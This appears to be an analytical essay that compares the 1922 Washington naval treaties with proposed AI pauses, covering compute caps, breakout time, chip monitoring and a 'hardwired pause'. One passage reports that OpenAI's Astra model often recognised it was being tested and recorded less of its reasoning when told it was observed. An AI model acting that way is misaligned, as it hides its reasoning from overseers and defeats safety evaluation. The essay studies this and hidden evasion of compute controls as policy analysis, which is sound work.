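| United States | None | |
| Japan | None | |
| British Empire | *Nelson* and *Rodney* (1922) | Exception in the 1922 treaty |
| France | *Dunkerque* (1932), *Strasbourg* (1934), *Richelieu* (1935), *Jean Bart* (1936) | Replacement allowance, apparently exceeded by the last two |
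| Italy | *Littorio* and *Vittorio Veneto* (1934) | Replacement allowance |
| Germany | Three *Deutschlands* (1929–32), *Scharnhorst* and *Gneisenau* (1935), *Bismarck* and *Tirpitz* (1936) | Treaty of Versailles, then a 1935 agreement with Britain |

The five signatories began eight capital ships in fifteen years. Britain alone had begun about forty in the ten years to 1914. The United States commissioned no new battleship between December 1923 and April 1941, and Japan none between October 1921 and December 1941. Britain laid down its next two on 1 January 1937, the day after the treaties expired, which suggests that by then the treaties were holding it back.

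### What would have happened without the treaties

These long gaps count as time bought only if the three largest navies would otherwise have kept building. There is good evidence that their governments were already looking for a way to stop. Jon Hoffman, a Marine Corps officer who taught history at the US Naval Academy, wrote in a 1991 article that Congress rejected President Wilson's 1919 proposal to double the American building programme, slowed the programme it had already approved, and cut the personnel budget below what the navy needed to man its existing ships. He also wrote that the British Cabinet decided in August 1919 to stop all warship construction in progress and to seek a treaty with the United States. Maurer and Maurer add that Britain's economy shrank by 9.7% in 1921, while newspaper owners campaigned against wasteful warship building.

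But these governments did not stop building warships. Britain ordered four enormous battlecruisers two years after deciding to halt construction. Costlow notes that Japan's naval budget rose nearly fivefold between 1917 and 1921. The United States still had 15 capital ships under construction when the conference opened. Each government wanted to save money, but was unwilling to stop building while its rivals continued.

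A month before the conference, President Harding told a friendly journalist off the record that if the other powers refused to agree, the United States would join the race in earnest. Maurer and Maurer think a failed conference would have let him push a naval programme through Congress. They may overestimate his influence, given how Congress had treated the navy since 1919. But the British and Japanese took the threat seriously. Austen Chamberlain, the British finance minister, and Admiral Kato both expected to lose a building race with the Americans.

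What happened in the categories where the treaties left room gives a better idea of the later 1920s. Hoffman found that from 1923 to 1932, Congress authorised one carrier, 22 other surface ships and six submarines, far fewer than the treaties allowed. In 1936 the United States was still more than 50,000 tons below its carrier limit, while Japan had built up to its own. A Congress that would not pay for permitted carriers would probably not have paid for many battleships either. (The comparison isn't perfect, because the navy's General Board had itself put carriers last on its list of requests and battleship modernisation first.)

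On this evidence, the treaties restrained Japan much more than the United States. Hoffman goes further, saying that the British and American navies would have been no bigger without them. This is plausible for ships begun after about 1924, but harder to believe for the hulls already on the slipways in 1922, because legislatures that have paid for most of a battleship usually fund the rest. The three navies would probably have finished some of those hulls and stretched out work on the others for years. A battleship lasts at least twenty years, so every hull cancelled in 1922 was missing from a fleet until the Second World War, even if nobody would have ordered another in the meantime.

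### Restraint or redirection

Two of the three largest navies began no battleships during the battleship holiday, so it is odd that Arms Control Wonk calls it "a fiction" on the grounds that competition moved to cruisers and submarines. On capital ships, the historians who credit the treaties with real restraint are more convincing than the sceptics. The sceptics have a stronger case on whether the interval helped the Western powers.

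Costlow argues that the treaties slowed American and British rearmament even below the permitted levels. Members of Congress hesitated to pay for ships that might have to be scrapped after the next conference. In Britain, according to a study he quotes, hopes of further reductions made it awkward for the Admiralty to ask for carriers and aircraft it was entitled to. Costlow also cites a historian's finding that American building lagged behind Japan's from 1921 to 1938, and that this restraint may have tempted Japan to race.

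Henry Stimson, who had led the American delegation in 1930, rejected this explanation in his autobiography and blamed Congress and the President, backed by the public. According to Arms Control Wonk, American plans as late as 1936 did not aim to reach the treaty limits until 1942. That is strong evidence that the limits themselves did not hold the United States back, but it doesn't settle Costlow's point about expectations. Members of Congress who opposed naval spending had good reason to cite the next conference, whether or not it was their real motive.

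The two sides also disagree about who gained. Hoffman calculates that Japan would have had about 55% of American capital-ship strength without an agreement, compared with 60% under it, and considers the difference minor. But by the time the treaties ended, Japan led the United States in cruisers and had reached parity in carriers. Hoffman attributes this to American neglect during the treaty years, but even so, Japan used those years better than the United States did.

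### Whether restraint stored up a surge

A pause might buy less time than it seems if progress then catches up. Writers on AI call the potential that builds up during a pause an "overhang". In 2023 Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at AI Impacts, looked for overhangs in the history of other technologies and concluded that they were uncommon. The clearest partial case was the land speed record. In an online discussion of the study, one reader proposed the Washington treaty as another example, since the United States built warships at an extraordinary rate after the limits ended.

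Heninger tested the idea on a dataset of total naval tonnage by country from 1865 to 2011. The data seemed to show an overhang for the United States between the wars and possibly for Italy, but for no other great power. Naval Gazing's author then persuaded him that the data were unreliable. They mixed warships with supply vessels and active ships with reserves, and some figures appeared to be wrong by a factor of ten. Heninger could not find a dataset for the period that was accurate even to within a factor of two. He also doubted that tonnage was the right measure, because it depends mostly on how threatened a country feels.

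The reader replied that total tonnage didn't matter, because carriers decided the Pacific war. Counting each small escort carrier as 0.3 of a fleet carrier, he calculated that the American carrier force grew more than eightfold during the war, from 7.3 to 61.2. Another participant answered that carriers were less dominant than he suggested, since gunfire from surface ships had sunk some carriers and carrier aircraft had sunk only two battleships at sea. More importantly, the participant argued, the United States built so many carriers because it was at war. With neither the treaties nor the war, it would not have had thirty fleet carriers in 1945.

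This answer is convincing, because the war is enough to explain why the United States built so fast afterward. Evidence of an overhang would have to show that the country built faster because it had built so little under the treaties. If anything, the halt in construction made restarting harder, at least in Britain, where the lack of battleship orders helped to close the Armstrong and Beardmore shipyards.

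The American surge created a different danger, because it gave Japan a reason to attack before it lost its lead. Maurer and Maurer describe how the Roosevelt administration ordered a fleet in the late 1930s that Japan could not match. Japan had started earlier, so it had a brief advantage that it knew it would lose. Costlow quotes a Japanese government paper of September 1941 predicting that the US Navy would overtake Japan's after the following autumn, and Japan attacked that December. A restraint that ends at different times for different parties can therefore give the one temporarily ahead a reason to act quickly.

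Another reader of the AI Impacts study pointed out that AI may differ from the technologies Heninger examined, because computing power could be the bottleneck and would keep getting cheaper during a pause. Unlike closed shipyards, chip factories would keep producing while developers waited.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a laboratory that pauses at one level of capability while its computing power keeps growing, so it catches up faster afterwards. In the paper's scenario, a 12-month pause at the start adds 0.028 to a measure of cumulative risk, because the laboratory keeps running its existing model. The pause later reduces that measure by 0.201, because the laboratory spends less time at the more dangerous levels. The net benefit shrinks the later the pause begins, and a pause that starts after month 12.8 raises total risk.

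The result assumes that the risk of each step forward rises only in proportion to the speed of progress. If moving twice as fast were more than twice as dangerous, even an early pause could add risk. The paper also cites a warning from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that chips left unused under an international agreement could lead to very fast progress once the agreement ended.

### What trigger thresholds have produced

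The thresholds now in law can buy time only if the disclosures and tests they require lead someone to stop. It isn't clear how much of the testing the laws have caused, because the leading companies were publishing safety evaluations before any of these duties applied.

There is no public record of a compute threshold stopping a training run. The best-known interruptions of 2026 had other causes. OpenAI voluntarily paused its largest run for a few weeks after finding that its Astra model was very good at hacking. In June the US government used export controls against Anthropic's Claude Fable, which was already finished (discussed in Shapira, *Why I'm Happy the Government BANNED Claude Fable*).

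The Astra case also shows that a test may not establish whether a model is safe. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that the model recognized about half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they could not determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. A developer can legally do this under a rule that requires only evaluation.

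### How long a compute cap could hold

*The Closing Window* sets out what a cap would need in order to last, but does not estimate how many years it would last. The regime it describes, like MIRI's draft agreement, combines a training cap, chip monitoring and limits on research. According to the paper, a regime of this kind without some limits on research would probably restrain AI for no more than "a few months".

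The regime works only if training a dangerous model still requires a large, monitored cluster and models trained below the threshold remain safe. The paper rates how easily governments could recover from various failures. It judges that they could fix broken chip monitoring and win back states that refuse inspection. Continued algorithmic progress is almost impossible to reverse, since nobody can make researchers forget a method. The same is true once someone has trained a catastrophically dangerous model, because nobody can verify its deletion. The largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Running a model may also take only a handful of chips, even if training it took 10,000 or more.

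The time a cap buys therefore depends on when it starts. If it takes effect a month after the first dangerous model exists, governments have to control every chip that could run the model, which is far harder than stopping large training runs. The paper also warns that nobody would know in advance when that model will appear, and recommends that governments start tracking chips before deciding whether to restrain anything.

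Enforcement depends on a second interval, the time a violator would need to reach a dangerous capability after breaking the agreement. Negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran called the equivalent "breakout time", and *AI breakout time*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies the idea to an AI pause. A higher cap lets a violator start closer to the dangerous capability, which leaves the other parties less time to catch the violation.

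*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) shows how breakout time can shrink while everyone complies. It models a 36-month pause between a leader and a follower. Neither trains a better model, so the visible gap between them stays the same, but both keep installing chips. As a rough illustration, if computing power doubled every six months, a breakout that would take 12 months at the start of the pause would take about three months after a year. At each review, each side decides whether it could still respond in time if the other defected. In the main case, the last review at which they have reason to keep complying comes at month 18.9, just over halfway through the pause. If computing power doubles every three months, it comes at month 10.9.

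Although these figures come from a model with assumed inputs, the mechanism is hard to avoid under an agreement that caps training but not chip production. A navy under the 1922 treaty could not build most of a battleship unnoticed, so its rivals had about as much warning in 1935 as in 1923.

### Halting the chips instead

In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed a "hardwired pause" to get around this problem. Governments would stop the production of chips that can train frontier models. Factories would instead make "inference-only" chips, which can run approved models but lack some of the operations needed for training. Some designs would build a particular model's parameters into the circuits. Existing training chips would go out of service as the new chips became available.

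One of the researchers, the Berkeley philosopher Wesley Holliday, suggested "maybe 10 years" in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. Three of the researchers wrote in Mint that a pause could last a decade or more, depending partly on how fast training becomes more efficient.

The supply chain is the strongest part of the case. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a review of enforcement methods, considers a pause feasible because only a few factories and suppliers matter. Three companies, for example, make all the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. The review also judges that no country could secretly build a factory for frontier chips today, because such plants are too large and complex. Chips already sold are harder to deal with, and the review acknowledges that the pause might fail without a thorough census of them, although they are expensive enough to leave long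 records of sales and taxes.

The proposal also assumes that the United States and China both want a pause, provided each can confirm that the other is pausing. This assumes away the main political obstacle. William Fithian, a Berkeley statistician and co-author, thinks the supplying countries could slow down a great power that refused, but that forcing it to pause completely would be much harder. He also says the verification tools are still under development.

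The ten-year figure depends most on how fast training becomes more efficient. Fithian estimates that training Astra took more than 100,000 chips for four to six months, and he argues that nobody could hide a project large enough to go well beyond it. His argument is persuasive now, but the number of chips required would fall as efficiency improved. If a dangerous model needs ten times Astra's chips, about a million, and inspectors can find any hidden cluster of more than 1,000, training would have to become 1,000 times as efficient before a hidden cluster could produce such a model. That would take 6.3 years if efficiency improved 3x a year, and 3.9 years at 6x. For the pause to last ten years, efficiency could improve by no more than about 2x a year, which is below all the main estimates of the recent rate.

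So the authors need the halt to slow research as well. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) presents a model in which it would. An AI agent's "time horizon" is how long a person takes to do the software tasks that the agent completes half the time. From 2019 to 2025, time horizons doubled about every seven months. The paper assumes that better algorithms come from experiments, which need computing power, and concludes that halving the growth of compute would halve the growth of time horizons. A sixteenfold increase would then take 56 months instead of 28. With no growth in compute, progress in this model would stop.

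Barnett's survey of past inventions, many of which took little compute, suggests almost the opposite. The halt goes further than a cap on single training runs because it gradually removes the hardware that researchers use for experiments. Even so, a few thousand old chips in a hidden laboratory would be enough for much of the work on Barnett's list. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that monitoring declared chips cannot rule out research in secret data centres. The *Time Horizon* forecast also does not account for the possibility that AI systems speed up research on fixed hardware. A decade seems possible if experiments are the bottleneck, but optimistic otherwise.

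The hardwired pause has one clear advantage over a plain compute cap. Factories would stop making training chips, so hardware growth would not shorten a violator's breakout time, and no stockpile of new training chips would have built up by the time the pause ended.

### A combined estimate

The following example is an illustration, not a forecast. Suppose a danger first appears in models trained with 10^27 FLOP, and an agreement caps training at 10^24. The gap is three orders of magnitude. If users can make up for one of these by running a model for longer, two remain, so efficiency has to improve by a factor of 100. At 6x a year:

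log(100) / log(6) ≈ 2.6 years

The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the example | Years until the danger fits under the cap |
|---|---|
| None | 2.6 |
| No allowance for extra inference | 3.9 |
| Efficiency improves 3x a year | 4.2 |
| Efficiency improves 16x a year | 1.7 |
| Distillation from older models cuts the compute needed by a further 2.5x | 2.1 |

If the allowance for inference is worth one order of magnitude, a model trained with 10^26 FLOP can already pose the danger when someone runs it for long enough, and models of that size exist. The 2.6-year figure therefore holds only if governments also control the largest models trained before the cap; otherwise the cap would not delay this danger. With that control, nearly all of the 2.6 years count as time bought, because the danger would arrive almost at once without an agreement.

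The naval powers signed their treaty in February 1922, and none of the three largest navies resumed building battleships until almost fifteen years later, nearly six times the interval in the example. Debt and reluctant legislatures explain some of that delay, but better ship design was never going to make the treaty limits meaningless within two or three years. The limits ended because Japan withdrew. A compute cap could also end through a withdrawal, but it would lose force even if every party stayed in.

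Two or three years could still be valuable, depending on how people used them. Scher and colleagues want their agreement to last until AI development can proceed without catastrophic risk, which makes safety research the main use of the time. Verification also has to improve in that time. If work on meters built into chips started only when the cap took effect, the cap in this example would probably have become ineffective before enough chips had them.

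The naval powers did not use the treaty years to settle the conflict between Japan and the United States over the western Pacific and China. In the 1930s, Britain and the United States tried to preserve the treaties after the conditions that produced them had gone. The naval historian John H. Maurer, quoted by Costlow, calls this "a serious strategic blunder". *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* finds that, when computing power does not grow, a pause in which a laboratory learns nothing only lengthens its exposure to the risks of the model it already has.
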